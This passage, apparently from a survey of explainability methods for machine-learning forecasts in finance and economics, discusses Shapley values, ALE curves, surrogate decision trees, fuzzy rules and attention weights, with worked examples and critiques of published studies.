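Borup and colleagues forecast US inflation with several machine-learning models and many inputs. They propose a "model accordance score", which compares the ranking of inputs by importance in the training data with their ranking by contribution to the error on new data. They used simulations to study several reasons the rankings can differ. The model may have fitted noise, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome may have changed since training, or an input's volatility may have changed. For example, an interest rate that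 barely moved during training will contribute little to the forecasts for those years, but much more once it starts to move more.

Sometimes the final goal is portfolio performance rather than forecast accuracy. *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to the performance of a portfolio built from the forecasts. This can rank inputs differently from a measure based on accuracy, because an input that improves forecasts only for stocks the portfolio never trades adds nothing to its performance.

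### The shape of an effect

Accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that Apley and Zhu published in 2020, draws a curve of how the average forecast changes with one input. It divides the input's range into short intervals. For each day whose value falls within an interval, it runs the model with the input at the top of the interval and again at the bottom, keeping that day's other inputs. It averages the differences within each interval and then adds the averages up from left to right:

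$$ALE_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in I_k} \bigl[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\bigr]$$

The *z* values are the edges of the intervals, *I* with subscript *k* is the set of days in interval *k*, *n* is the number of days in that set, and *K(x)* is the interval that contains *x*. The last term inside *f* stands for the day's other inputs. Software usually shifts the finished curve so that its average is zero.

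In the example, the curve for *m* is a straight line with a slope of 0.4. For volume, suppose one interval runs from 1.4 to 1.6 and contains five days, two of which had *d* above 25. Crossing the interval adds 6 points to the forecast on those two days and nothing on the other three, so the volume curve rises by the average, 2.4 points, and is flat everywhere else.

An older method, the partial dependence plot, sets volume to each value in turn on every day in the dataset and averages the predictions. If only one day in ten was turbulent, its curve would rise by 0.6, compared with 2.4 for ALE. The ALE figure is higher because turbulence and heavy trading tend to occur together, so turbulent days are more common near the volume threshold than in the dataset as a whole. García-García and colleagues prefer ALE for correlated economic inputs because it makes only small changes to real days, whereas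 partial dependence can average over conditions that never occur together. But ALE still gives an average, so its curve would not show that the effect in this example is 6 on some days and zero on the rest.

People also use plots of Shapley values to see how a forecast changes with an input. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) did this for Canadian inflation, using boosted trees and 172 months of data. The model's inflation forecast hardly changed while past unemployment was between about 5% and 8%, but fell steeply above about 10%. Unemployment was that high only during the pandemic shock of 2020, so the steep fall may not be a general rule. Agyekum also trained LSTM and GRU networks but compared only their accuracy, so the plots don't show what those networks learned.

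### Rankings for stock returns and volatility

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, produced the best-known ranking of inputs for predicting stock returns. They trained linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks on data from almost 30,000 US stocks between 1957 and 2016. To score an input, they set all its values to zero and measured how much less of the variation in returns the model explained. Recent price trends ranked highest, followed by measures of liquidity and volatility, and the rankings were largely similar across the different kinds of model.

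These scores concern accuracy on the training data. On new data, the best networks explained only about 0.4% of the variation in monthly returns. That can be valuable to an investor with thousands of stocks, but with so little explained, an input can easily help fit past returns without helping to forecast new ones.

Christensen and colleagues derived importance scores for volatility forecasting models from ALE curves, giving inputs with steep or uneven curves higher scores than those with flat ones. Their models, which included neural networks, agreed on the most important inputs but ranked them differently. According to García-García and colleagues, curves of this kind can also reveal thresholds in the effects of past volatility and economic conditions. However, importance scores based on these curves measure how much a model relies on an input, so they would be just as high if the model's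 response to that input were a mistake.

### Unemployment one year ahead

Buckmann and Joseph (2022), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting*, compared these ideas on one task at the Bank of England. They forecast the change in US unemployment a year ahead from ten inputs, including past unemployment, industrial production, consumption and the S&P 500. Every model made 359 monthly forecasts for 1990 to 2019. They retrained the machine-learning models once a year on a growing span of past data. The average error was 0.56 percentage points for boosted trees, 0.59 for a neural network, 0.61 for a formula that used only past unemployment, and 0.64 for ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small.

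Shapley values and permutation importance ranked the inputs differently. In a random forest, for instance, the three-month Treasury bill rate looked more important by permutation. When Buckmann and Joseph shuffled the inputs but measured the change in the forecasts instead of the change in the error, the ranking was closer to the one from Shapley values. They also trained models on samples from the whole period, so that training and test months came from the same years, and the error-based ranking then agreed closely with the Shapley values. The original disagreement therefore came largely from relationships that had changed between the training and test years.

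The neural network and the three other machine-learning methods learned similar shapes. A large fall in the S&P 500 raised the unemployment forecast a lot, while a large rise lowered it only a little. Ridge regression could fit only a straight line. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that a shape is a quirk of one of them. But these plots also came from models trained on the whole period, so they describe patterns that no forecaster could have learned in 1995.

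Using more inputs made the explanations much harder to read. Going from ten inputs to 97 reduced the neural network's error only from 0.59 to 0.57. With 97 inputs, the ten most important accounted for 34% of the variation in the network's forecasts, and 47 were needed to reach 80%. The shapes also no longer matched across methods. Compressing the 97 series into two combined ones cut the error to 0.52, but each combined series mixed so many indicators that it had no simple economic meaning.

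### Testing whether contributions match outcomes

A ranking does not indicate how certain anyone can be that an input matters. Buckmann and Joseph use Shapley regressions, a method that Joseph developed in 2019, to test this. They regress the actual outcomes on the Shapley values from the forecasts:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *y* is the actual change in unemployment and φ is the contribution of input *k* to the forecast for month *t*. A coefficient of 1 means that when the input raised the forecast by one point, the outcome was on average one point higher, with the other contributions held constant. A coefficient above 1 means the model responded too weakly to the input, and one between 0 and 1 means it responded too strongly. If the coefficient is zero or negative, higher contributions did not go with higher outcomes. The test is therefore whether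 the data rule out a coefficient of zero or less.

In the boosted trees, six of the ten inputs passed at the 1% level. The coefficients for industrial production (1.13) and the S&P 500 (0.94) were close to 1, so the model's response to both was about the right size. The coefficient for business loans was 3.09, which suggests that the model responded to them much too weakly.

Ridge regression relied on personal income, but that variable's contributions did not match the outcomes. Personal income supplied 14% of the total size of the model's contributions, the fourth-largest share, but had a coefficient of −0.66 and a p-value of 0.87. A chart of average Shapley values would have shown it as one of the model's main inputs without revealing the mismatch.

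Buckmann and Joseph report this test for the boosted trees and ridge regression but not for the neural network, although it would work for any model. Forecasts of yearly changes made in successive months overlap by eleven months, so 359 forecasts contain far fewer than 359 independent pieces of evidence. Unless the test allows for this, its p-values will be too small.

### Groups of consumer prices

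The methods so far explain a model that is already trained. A data buyer may instead want to know how much a dataset would improve a new model. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, answer this question for the individual price quotes behind UK consumer price inflation. They summarised each month's price changes in 11 categories of spending and trained boosted trees on these summaries to forecast inflation up to 24 months ahead. They then combined this forecast with one from macroeconomic series and one from inflation's own history, giving more weight to whichever had recently done well.

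Chen and colleagues sorted the inputs into five groups to find out which parts of the price data helped. Five groups have only 32 subsets, so they could evaluate every one. For each subset, they retrained the trees on those groups alone, combined the three forecasts again and recorded how far the average error fell compared with using no price data. Retraining avoids having to fill in missing inputs with artificial values. It often requires too much computation, but they kept the total to about 1.3 times that of training the full model once by reusing the settings they had already chosen for it.

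The Shapley values below are percentage reductions in the average error, averaged over the 24 horizons:

| Group | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices that did not change | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Average and middle of the price changes | −0.78 | 0.68 |
| Largest price increases | −0.20 | 0.77 |
| Largest price cuts | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Month of the year | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Total | −0.40 | 2.91 |

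Before 2020, the price data made the combined forecast very slightly worse. After 2020, every group except the share of unchanged prices helped. An average over all ten years would have hidden this reversal. The month of the year has the highest score even though the other two forecasts already allow for seasons, so its value must come from combining the season with the price data.

The total gain is under 3%, and the later period contains only one surge in inflation, so it is uncertain whether the same groups would help in the next one. The scores are also for boosted trees, not neural networks.

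### Training data and revised data

Statistical agencies revise many economic series for years after first publishing them. A model trained on today's version therefore uses figures that nobody had on the forecast dates. Agyekum and Obese (2026) examined how this affects explanations in *Forecasting in the Fog*. They trained random forests to forecast US consumer price index (CPI) inflation three months ahead, once with the figures available on each date and once with the revised figures. They retrained the models every month and computed SHAP values only for the new forecast, which gave 208 forecasts from 2007 to 2026.

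One of the nine inputs was inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. When revised data replaced real-time data, its average SHAP value rose from 0.039 to 0.778, moving it from sixth place to first, while the value for current CPI inflation fell from 0.834 to 0.223. The forest's typical error hardly changed, from 0.92 to 0.90 points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this change in which inputs mattered most.

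Agyekum and Obese conclude that PCE inflation was important largely in hindsight, because the first published figures were too unreliable to be useful to the forest. But the size of the revisions they report casts doubt on this. The largest changed annual PCE inflation by 11.1 percentage points, more than the gap between its highest and lowest values since 2000. Revisions this large more likely arose because the agency sometimes changes the index's reference year, which rescales every value. Calculating inflation from an old value on one scale and a new value on another would give a false rate. If such errors entered the real-time data, they could explain why the forest made little use of PCE inflation, even if genuine revisions were small.

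The two inflation measures are also close substitutes. Their scores add up to 0.87 with real-time data and 1.00 with revised data, so the forest relied on recent inflation about as much in both cases. Scoring them as a group would have removed most of the twentyfold change. The result is good evidence that the version of the data can greatly change a ranking, but only weak evidence about how much ordinary revisions matter.

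The same study shows that SHAP values can depend on which months an explanation covers. With real-time data, payroll growth had an average SHAP value of 0.655 when Agyekum and Obese explained a single forest on its training data, but 0.332 on new forecasts. Unemployment's average value rose from 0.025 to 0.107. Even on new forecasts, SHAP values measure how much the forest relies on each input, not how accurate its forecasts are. Repeating the latest inflation figure gave a typical error of 0.81 at this horizon, and the forest did worse, so the inputs with the highest SHAP values contributed most to a poor forecast.

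Revisions also had little effect on accuracy in the unemployment study. When Buckmann and Joseph repeated their comparison with real-time data for 2000 to 2019, the neural network's average error was 0.67 points, compared with 0.66 with revised data. They attribute the small loss mainly to the one-month publication delay. However, they did not recompute the importance scores, and the inflation study shows that explanations can differ even when errors are similar.

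## Decision rules

A decision rule states the thresholds and combinations of inputs behind a forecast, which importance scores leave out. One rule for the example forecaster is:

IF *d* is above 25 AND *v* is above 1.5, THEN the forecast is at least 25.

The rule shows this combination, which today's Shapley values (9 for *d* and 3 for *v*) do not. But the rule leaves out the amounts, so forecasts of 26 and 60 both satisfy it.

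### Coverage and precision

A rule's coverage is the share of days on which its conditions hold. Its precision is the share of those days on which the model makes the stated forecast. Suppose the stated forecast is at least 25, the conditions hold on 20 of 250 trading days, and the model forecasts at least 25 on 18 of those 20. Coverage is then 8% and precision 90%. Neither number counts the forecasts of at least 25 that the rule misses. If the model made 30 such forecasts that year, the rule accounts for only 18. Precision also measures agreement with the model, not the market, so a rule can have 100% precision even when the model is usually wrong.

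The example rule has both faults:

| *d* | *m* | *v* | Forecast | Conditions hold? | Forecast at least 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 2 | 30 | yes | yes |
| 26 | 10 | 2 | 24.4 | yes | no |
| 40 | 30 | 1 | 32 | no | yes |

The rule fails on the second day because the month before was very calm. Adding "AND *m* is at least 12.5" makes the rule always hold, but it then covers fewer days. Covering the third day requires another rule, such as "IF *d* is at least 30 AND *m* is at least 22.5". That rule still misses a day with *d* at 50, *m* at 10 and normal volume, when the forecast is 28. The list of rules keeps growing because the forecast depends on a sum of inputs, while each condition tests only one input.

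### The smallest change that alters a forecast

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the forecast. Suppose a risk manager must act whenever the forecast is at least 25, and asks what would have kept today's forecast below 25. Volume of 1.5 times normal would have been enough, because it removes the jump and lowers the forecast to 24. A fall in *d* from 30 to 25 would also have been enough, lowering the forecast to 22. If only the monthly average had changed, it would have had to fall from 20 to below 7.5.

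Which of these changes is smallest depends on the scale, which the method's designer has to choose. In percentage terms, *d* needs to fall by 17% and *v* by 25%. But if volume usually varies much more from day to day than volatility does, the change in volume is the less unusual of the two.

A rule gives conditions that keep the forecast high, but the forecast can stay high even when those conditions are not met. With *d* at 40, *m* at 30 and *v* at 2, the forecast is 38. Returning volume (*v*) to normal breaks the rule, but the forecast only falls to 32, which is still high. A trader who wants to know what would reverse a forecast therefore needs a counterfactual.

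### Trees that imitate a network

One way to get rules from a network is to train a decision tree to imitate it. Researchers run the network on data from many days, record its forecasts and fit the tree to those forecasts instead of the actual outcomes. Each split in the tree is a yes-or-no question about one input, and each path from the first question to a final answer is a rule. Fidelity is the share of new cases in which the tree and the network give the same forecast.

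Many networks are hard to copy with a decision tree. When volume is normal, the example forecast reaches 25 once *d* and *m* add up to 52.5. On a chart of *d* against *m*, that boundary is a slanted line. A tree can only split the chart horizontally or vertically, so it has to approximate the line with a staircase, and a close match takes many steps.

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, changed the network instead. Their method, tree regularisation, adds a penalty to the training objective:

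$$\min_W \; \sum_n \text{loss}\bigl(y_n, \hat{y}_n(W)\bigr) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

Here *W* is the network's weights, and Ω is the average number of tests each case goes through in a decision tree that imitates the network. The number λ sets the weight given to simplicity relative to accuracy. Growing a tree provides no gradient for training, so a second, small network learns to estimate Ω from the weights.

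Decision trees reproduced the predictions of GRUs trained on artificial, medical and speech data with fidelity between 0.81 and 0.93. One tree predicted high death rates for some young sepsis patients without organ failure, and low rates for some who had it. These odd rules led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Importance scores for age and organ failure would not have exposed the problem, because it lay in how the network combined the two variables.

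Wu and Wang (2019), in *Preliminary Study on Interpreting Stock Price Forecasting Based on Tree Regularization*, applied the method to a GRU that forecasts whether a price will rise or fall, using a few Chinese stocks and the Shanghai stock exchange's main index. The rules of the resulting tree, called GRU-Tree, reflected mean reversion, the tendency of prices to fall back after a strong rise and recover after a sharp drop. Its fidelity to the GRU was about 0.8.

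Arsenault and colleagues class GRU-Tree as interpretable in its own right. However, the GRU makes the forecast and the tree is a separate model, so the explanation is post-hoc, even though the penalty influenced how the network learned.

A fidelity of 0.8 means that the tree and the network give different forecasts on about 50 of 250 trading days. Because the forecast is only "up" or "down", the tree's rule on those days supports the opposite trade. A trader can detect these days by running both models, and should discard the rule whenever the forecasts differ. A tree can also score 0.8 without having learned anything about the network. If the network forecast a rise on 80% of days, a tree that always predicted "up" would get that score.

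### From 0.8 to 0.97

The follow-up, *Stock Price Forecasting and Rule Extraction* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), used a simpler penalty and stocks from ten industries in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland Chinese companies. It reports a fidelity of 0.99, although Arsenault and colleagues put the figure at about 0.97. Moving averages of the price dominated the rules.

The penalty came from Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*. It has two parts:

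$$\Omega(W) = \lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert W_l^{\top} W_l - I \rVert_1$$

*Wₗ* is the weight matrix of layer *l*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term adds up the sizes of all the weights and pushes most of them towards zero, so that each unit responds to few inputs. A unit that responds to a single input has a horizontal or vertical boundary, like a tree's. The second term discourages units from duplicating one another. The two terms don't guarantee a network that a tree can copy, because later layers can still add single-input units together to produce a slanted boundary.

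Schaaf and colleagues tested feed-forward networks on eight datasets, none of them financial. The penalty raised fidelity from 0.81 to 0.92 on hospital readmissions and changed it by 0.05 or less on the other seven datasets. The penalty may therefore not be the main reason for the improvement in the stock forecasts, where the data also changed. Wu, Zhao and colleagues sorted technical indicators into a few categories, and a tree can copy a network more easily when each input has only a few possible values.

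At a fidelity of 0.97, the tree and the network give different predictions on seven or eight days in a year of 250. Their accuracy can differ by at most three percentage points, because their predictions match on all the remaining days. This weakens the case for keeping the network. The GRU's accuracy was between 68% and 70%, so a firm could use the tree alone and lose little accuracy at worst. The rules would then be the forecaster, and their fidelity to the network would no longer matter.

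### What an average fidelity can hide

The few disagreements may fall on the most important days. Suppose the example forecast reaches 25 on only five of a year's 250 trading days. A tree that never gives a high forecast agrees with the model on the other 245, so its fidelity is 0.98, but it cannot explain any of the days that a risk manager would ask about. Anyone publishing a surrogate should therefore report its fidelity separately for high forecasts and turbulent periods. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) offers a partial remedy when one tree imitates a network poorly. It trains the network so that a different small tree can imitate it in each region of the input space. In finance, the regions could be calm and turbulent markets, though a tree for turbulent markets would have few days to learn from.

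A tree can also agree with a model while relying on different inputs. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of turning a random forest into a simpler model or a set of rules, using 11 simulated settings and 67 real datasets. The methods that best reproduced the forest's predictions did not always use the same variables as the forest. These results concern random forests, but a tree fitted to a network's outputs has the same weakness. If two moving averages are nearly identical, the tree may use one and the network the other, with little effect on fidelity.

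The extracted rules can also change from one training run to another. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights and extracted a tree from each. In one test on the readmissions data, the trees had an average fidelity of 0.98, but all ten trees gave the same answer for only 59% of patients. Each tree matched its own network closely, but the networks differed. Requiring all ten to agree is a strict test, but a firm that retrains its model every month should still expect some rules to change even when the market has not changed.

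### Rules inside the model

A designer can instead build the rules into the forecaster. Many such models use fuzzy logic, which replaces a sharp threshold with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Suppose volatility is "high" to degree 0 at 20 or below and to degree 1 at 30 or above, rising evenly in between. Volatility of 26 is then high to degree 0.6. Likewise, if trading is "heavy" to degree 0 at normal volume and to degree 1 at twice normal, volume of 1.75 times normal is heavy to degree 0.75.

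A rule that requires two conditions usually applies to the smaller of their degrees. "IF volatility is high AND trading is heavy, THEN the forecast is high" therefore applies to degree 0.6. A second rule, "IF volatility is not high, THEN the forecast is normal", applies to degree 0.4. The conclusions of these Mamdani rules are also fuzzy words, so the model must convert them into a number. If "high" is centred on 30 and "normal" on 15, a simple weighted average gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 24. Full Mamdani systems average over the whole shape of each word's membership curve, not just its centre. In a neuro-fuzzy network, training adjusts where each word begins and ends.

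Arsenault and colleagues describe several stock forecasters of this kind. A 2019 model by Rajab and Sharma groups similar past cases and turns the centre of each group into a starting rule. Training then adjusts the rules within limits meant to keep them readable, and a last step removes some of them. A 2022 network by Xie and colleagues combines fuzzy rules with convolutional layers to forecast the S&P 500. One of its rules predicts a low close tomorrow if the price was normal four days ago, low on the next three days and normal today.

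A rule such as "if prices are low, tomorrow's close will be low" takes only seconds to read, but a trader can't use it without knowing which prices count as "low" and whether a low close means a fall from today. Several rules usually apply at once to different degrees, so a single rule gives only part of the reason for a forecast. The rules are faithful to the model if they produce the forecast directly from the prices, but if other layers transform the prices first, the words in the rules may no longer describe the prices themselves.

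The number of possible rules also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three words for each of five days there are 243 combinations, and with ten inputs there are 59,049. Ferdaus and colleagues (2022) used evolutionary search to limit the rules in a model of stock indices, but limiting the number of rules does not make each one readable. Few portfolio managers could use the IF-THEN rule that Arsenault and colleagues reproduce as an example, because its condition is that the data lie close to a formula with five inputs and twelve coefficient bounds, and its conclusion repeats the formula.

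Belief rules assign a degree of belief to each possible outcome. For example, if the trend is up and trading is heavy, a rule might assign belief 0.6 to a price rise, 0.3 to no change and 0.1 to a fall. Yin and colleagues published a stock model in 2023 that uses such rules and is not a conventional neural network. Experts write the initial rules, and training then adjusts the rules' weights. The design follows 11 criteria, including simplicity, consistency and reasonable use of the experts' knowledge. Without such limits, training could reverse a rule's meaning without changing the expert's wording. Starting with experts' rules makes them easy to understand and helps when data are scarce, but a rule may look sensible because an expert wrote it, even if the data give it little support.

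Another option is to make only the last step readable. In a 2021 system by Li and colleagues, software extracts facts about terrorist attacks from news headlines, and a decision tree then combines them with market data. In one example, the tree predicted that the market would fall because the S&P 500 had dropped that day and there had been attacks in the previous two days. A user can check that reasoning, but the tree does not show whether the software extracted the facts correctly.

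### Rules from importance scores

PHAR, the method in Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa's *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025), turns importance scores into rules. It starts with SHAP or LIME scores for every time step of one case and keeps only the highest-scoring inputs. It then varies those inputs together at random, leaves the rest unchanged, and looks for a range of each input within which the model's prediction stays the same. The ranges, joined by AND, form the rule.

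This approach can miss a condition that a rule needs. In the example, *d* and *v* have today's two highest Shapley values, so a method that kept only two inputs would vary those and hold *m* at 20. It would find roughly the rule at the start of this section, with upper limits added. That rule fails when *m* is 10, which the method would not have tested. PHAR therefore measures each rule's coverage and precision (called "confidence" in PHAR) on separate test cases.

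Mozolewski and colleagues tested PHAR on 43 general time-series datasets, using networks that combine convolutional and recurrent layers. The networks classified whole series instead of forecasting their next values. For one heartbeat recording, PHAR turned the SHAP scores into a rule with 14 conditions, a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02. Anchor, an older method that searches for rules directly, produced a rule with two conditions, a precision of 0.90 and a coverage of 0.20.

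The perfect precision means very little, because a coverage of 0.02 is only one of the 50 test recordings (a quarter of the dataset's 200), presumably the one the rule was meant to explain. The Anchor rule is much more informative because it covers ten recordings and is right about nine of them. A precision figure should always come with the number of cases it is based on.

PHAR can also merge the rules that different methods produce for the same case. Keeping every condition raised the average rule length from 23.6 to 42.6 conditions. A statistical selection step called the lasso instead shortened the rules and improved a combined measure of precision and coverage. Mozolewski and colleagues also show what they call counterfactuals, but these are real test cases from the opposite class, not the smallest change that would alter the model's prediction.

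LIMREF, a 2022 method by Rajapaksha and Bergmeir, uses rules to explain numerical forecasts. It gathers time series similar to the one being forecast, generates artificial variations of them and derives rules from the model's forecasts for those variations. Some rules give conditions that support the forecast, and others give conditions that would change it.

### Inputs that are enough to keep the forecast

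A precise rule is based on a sufficient set of inputs, meaning that while those inputs stay near their present values, the output stays about the same whatever the other inputs do. *Shapley-Based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models* (Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon, 2026) compares ordinary SHAP with νSHAP, a variant that scores inputs by sufficiency. νSHAP uses the Shapley formula but replaces the forecast for each set of inputs with a 1 if the set is sufficient and a 0 if it is not.

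In the example, suppose the comparison cases are the eight combinations of baseline and present values, and a set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at today's values keeps the forecast at 25 or more. Fixing *d* and *v* gives a forecast of 28 or 30, depending on *m*, so these two inputs are sufficient. No other pair or single input is. The νSHAP scores are therefore one-half for *d*, one-half for *v* and zero for *m*, compared with Shapley values of 9, 3 and 2. The equal scores for *d* and *v* correctly indicate that a high forecast needs both. But the scores depend on the comparison cases. With *m* at 5 and the other inputs at today's values, the forecast is 24. If the cases included such a day, only all three inputs together would be sufficient, and each would score one-third.

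Afzali and colleagues study calibration, which means finding the settings that make a volatility model match a set of option prices. Their feed-forward networks estimate these settings, such as long-run variance, from a grid of implied volatilities, the volatilities that would justify the prices of options with different strikes and expiry dates. This is not forecasting, and the data are simulated. SHAP concentrated importance in small regions of the grid, mostly among options close to expiry or with strikes far from the current price. νSHAP spread importance more widely, which Afzali and colleagues interpret as a sign that many options carry overlapping information.

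Part of this spread may come from the test itself. The test compared each case with only 100 others, and two cases matched on an input only if they differed by at most 0.05 on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1. If the inputs roughly follow a bell curve, about four of the 100 cases would match on a typical input, and usually none would match on two. When no case matches, the test finds no counterexample and counts the inputs as sufficient, so almost any pair of inputs could pass.

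A retraining experiment gives better evidence of overlap. Afzali and colleagues kept only the short-expiry part of one grid, about a third of its 54 inputs, and trained the network again. The average error fell slightly, from 0.00046 to 0.00039, which may be chance. The discarded inputs were clearly not needed, but νSHAP may not have been necessary to identify them. SHAP also gave more weight to short expiries, and the researchers did not compare the reduced grid with one chosen another way.

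### Proving that a rule holds

Precision on past days cannot show that a rule will hold on every possible day. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) examines how hard it is to prove that a rule always holds. It defines a rule as applying to a network only if the conclusion holds for every input that meets the conditions, so a single exception refutes the rule. The day with *d* at 26, *m* at 10 and *v* at 2 is an exception to the example rule, and running the model once is enough to confirm it.

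Proving that a rule has no exceptions is much harder. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, Wurm shows that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every such network. Checking a particular small network may still be feasible. A full check also considers impossible combinations of inputs, so a financial user would first have to exclude those from the rule's conditions.

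Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that they determine the output for every input. Adding the rule "IF *m* is below 12, THEN the forecast is below 25" to the example rule would make the set inconsistent, because the two rules contradict each other on the day that refuted the first. Checking consistency or exhaustiveness is at least as hard as checking a single rule, so a long list may contain contradictions that nobody has found.

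### Thresholds after the market changes

Even a proven rule can become less useful when the market changes. Suppose the market turns much calmer and *m* settles around 10, while the example forecaster stays the same. The example rule fails whenever *d* is between 25 and 27.5, even if trading is heavy. Its precision falls because the mix of days has changed. In a permanently more volatile market, *d* might be above 25 on most days. The rule would still be true, but it would no longer pick out unusual days.

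Thresholds measured against recent conditions adapt better than fixed ones. If trading volume doubles over the years, the volume threshold of 1.5 times normal still identifies unusually heavy trading. A volatility threshold of 25 stays the same even if typical volatility changes. Rules that compare today's price with its moving average adapt in a similar way to the volume rule. But relative thresholds do not help if the market's behaviour changes. A mean-reversion rule may describe a network perfectly and still lose money in a market where rising prices keep rising.

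Retraining changes the model, so every rule needs checking again. Users can monitor coverage daily without waiting for outcomes. If a rule's coverage jumps from 8% of days to 40%, the market or the data have changed, and the old precision figure is no longer reliable.

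## Which past periods a forecast rests on

A neural forecaster takes recent values as inputs and turns them into a forecast using what it learned from older episodes during training. An analyst who asks which past periods a forecast rests on may therefore be asking about time importance, which is how much each recent period in the inputs moved the forecast, or about historical precedents, which are the episodes in the training data that the forecast draws on. For example, if a network forecasts next week's volatility from the last 92 trading days, 2008 has no time importance. But if its training data include 2008, the network may forecast high volatility because the last 92 days resemble autumn 2008.

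### Attention weights

Many studies read time importance from a network's attention weights. A transformer computes two lists of numbers for each day in its input, a key and a value. It also computes a query for the position it is working on, often the latest day. It compares the query with every key to give each day a score, and then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{n}}}{\sum_s e^{\,q \cdot k_s/\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

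Here *q* is the query, *kₜ* and *vₜ* are the key and value of day *t*, and *n* is how many numbers a key contains. Recurrent networks with attention often calculate the scores differently but usually turn them into weights in the same way. If the scaled scores are 2 for yesterday, 1 for the day before and 0 for the day before that, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Researchers usually plot attention weights as a heat map, with time on one axis, the inputs on the other and stronger colours for larger weights. Arsenault and colleagues explain that adding up the weights for a period across all inputs gives the importance of that period, and adding up the weights for an input across all periods gives the importance of that input.

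A heat map is easy to misread because it leaves out the values that the weights multiply. If yesterday's value is 0 and the previous day's is 10, yesterday adds nothing to the output and the previous day adds 2.4, even though yesterday has the strongest colour. The weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a period raised or lowered the forecast. They also always sum to 1, so some period will look important even when none is informative.

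### Attention in stock and index models

An ordinary LSTM mixes all its inputs in one internal state, so a weight on a day does not show which input mattered. The interpretable LSTM that Guo and colleagues published in 2019 keeps a separate state for each input and computes attention over both inputs and time steps. Arsenault and colleagues report that it forecast the NASDAQ 100 index from member companies' shares better than the opaque models in the same test. NetApp, 21st Century Fox and TripAdvisor had the highest importance.

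None of these was among the largest companies in the index, which weights large companies more heavily. The ranking may still describe the network correctly, since share prices tend to move together, but it does not reliably show which companies move the index.

Dandelion, a 2020 network by Zhou and colleagues, forecasts company revenues from financial data, news and weather. Its attention weights were larger for more recent periods, which Arsenault and colleagues consider sensible because recent information should matter more. This is weak evidence that the weights accurately show which periods the model relies on, since one would expect almost any method to favour recent data.

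MAGNN, a 2022 network by Cheng and colleagues, combines market data, events and news. Its attention weights favoured events when the predicted return was high and market data when it was low. Arsenault and colleagues take these weights as proof that every type of data was important. However, the usual attention formula gives a positive weight to every input, including data that do not help. Removing one type of data and retraining the network would be a better test.

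### The dispute over attention as explanation

Three papers from 2019 tested whether attention weights explain a network's output. All three used networks that classify text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance, the gradient and the effect of removing the word. The attention weights mostly agreed only weakly with these measures. They then kept the rest of each trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that would give nearly the same output, and they often found some. If the weight can move from one word to another without affecting the output, a heat map that highlights the first word does not show that the output depended on that word.

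In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith removed items from a network's attention by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the others. Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, but it rarely changed the network's decision. When they removed items in order, starting with the largest weight, it often took many removals to change the decision, and a ranking based on gradients often needed fewer. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

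In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each output after training, although a real network learns its attention together with its other parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to give similar outputs with different attention. This was harder, and the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones when a simpler network had to rely on them. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one possible. But on some datasets, giving every word the same weight hardly reduced accuracy, so a heat map of attention explains very little about those networks.

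The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation must do. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results suggest that learned attention often contains information about the task, but they do not show whether the forecast would change if a highlighted period had been different, which a trader usually wants to know.

With market data, attention weights may also be a poor guide to which past days a forecast rests on. Volatility on neighbouring days is similar, unlike neighbouring words in a text, which usually differ, so a network could move its attention from Monday to Tuesday with little effect on the forecast. In a recurrent network, Tuesday's state includes information from Monday and earlier days, so a large weight on Tuesday may reflect something that happened the week before. A transformer with several layers has a similar problem, because its later layers combine positions that the earlier layers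 have already mixed.

Anyone with access to the forecaster can run two simple checks. The first is to retrain it with equal attention weights and see whether accuracy falls. The second is to replace the data for a highlighted period with ordinary values and see whether the forecast changes more than it does when other periods are replaced.

### Shapley values for windows and events

Shapley values can also measure time importance, without using the network's internal weights. Vector SHAP groups all the lags of one variable, and the same idea works for all the variables in one period. In the example forecaster, yesterday's volatility *d* and volume *v* form one period and the average of the month before, *m*, forms the other:

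| Periods at today's values | Forecast |
|---|---|
| neither | 16 |
| earlier month | 18 |
| yesterday | 28 |
| both | 30 |

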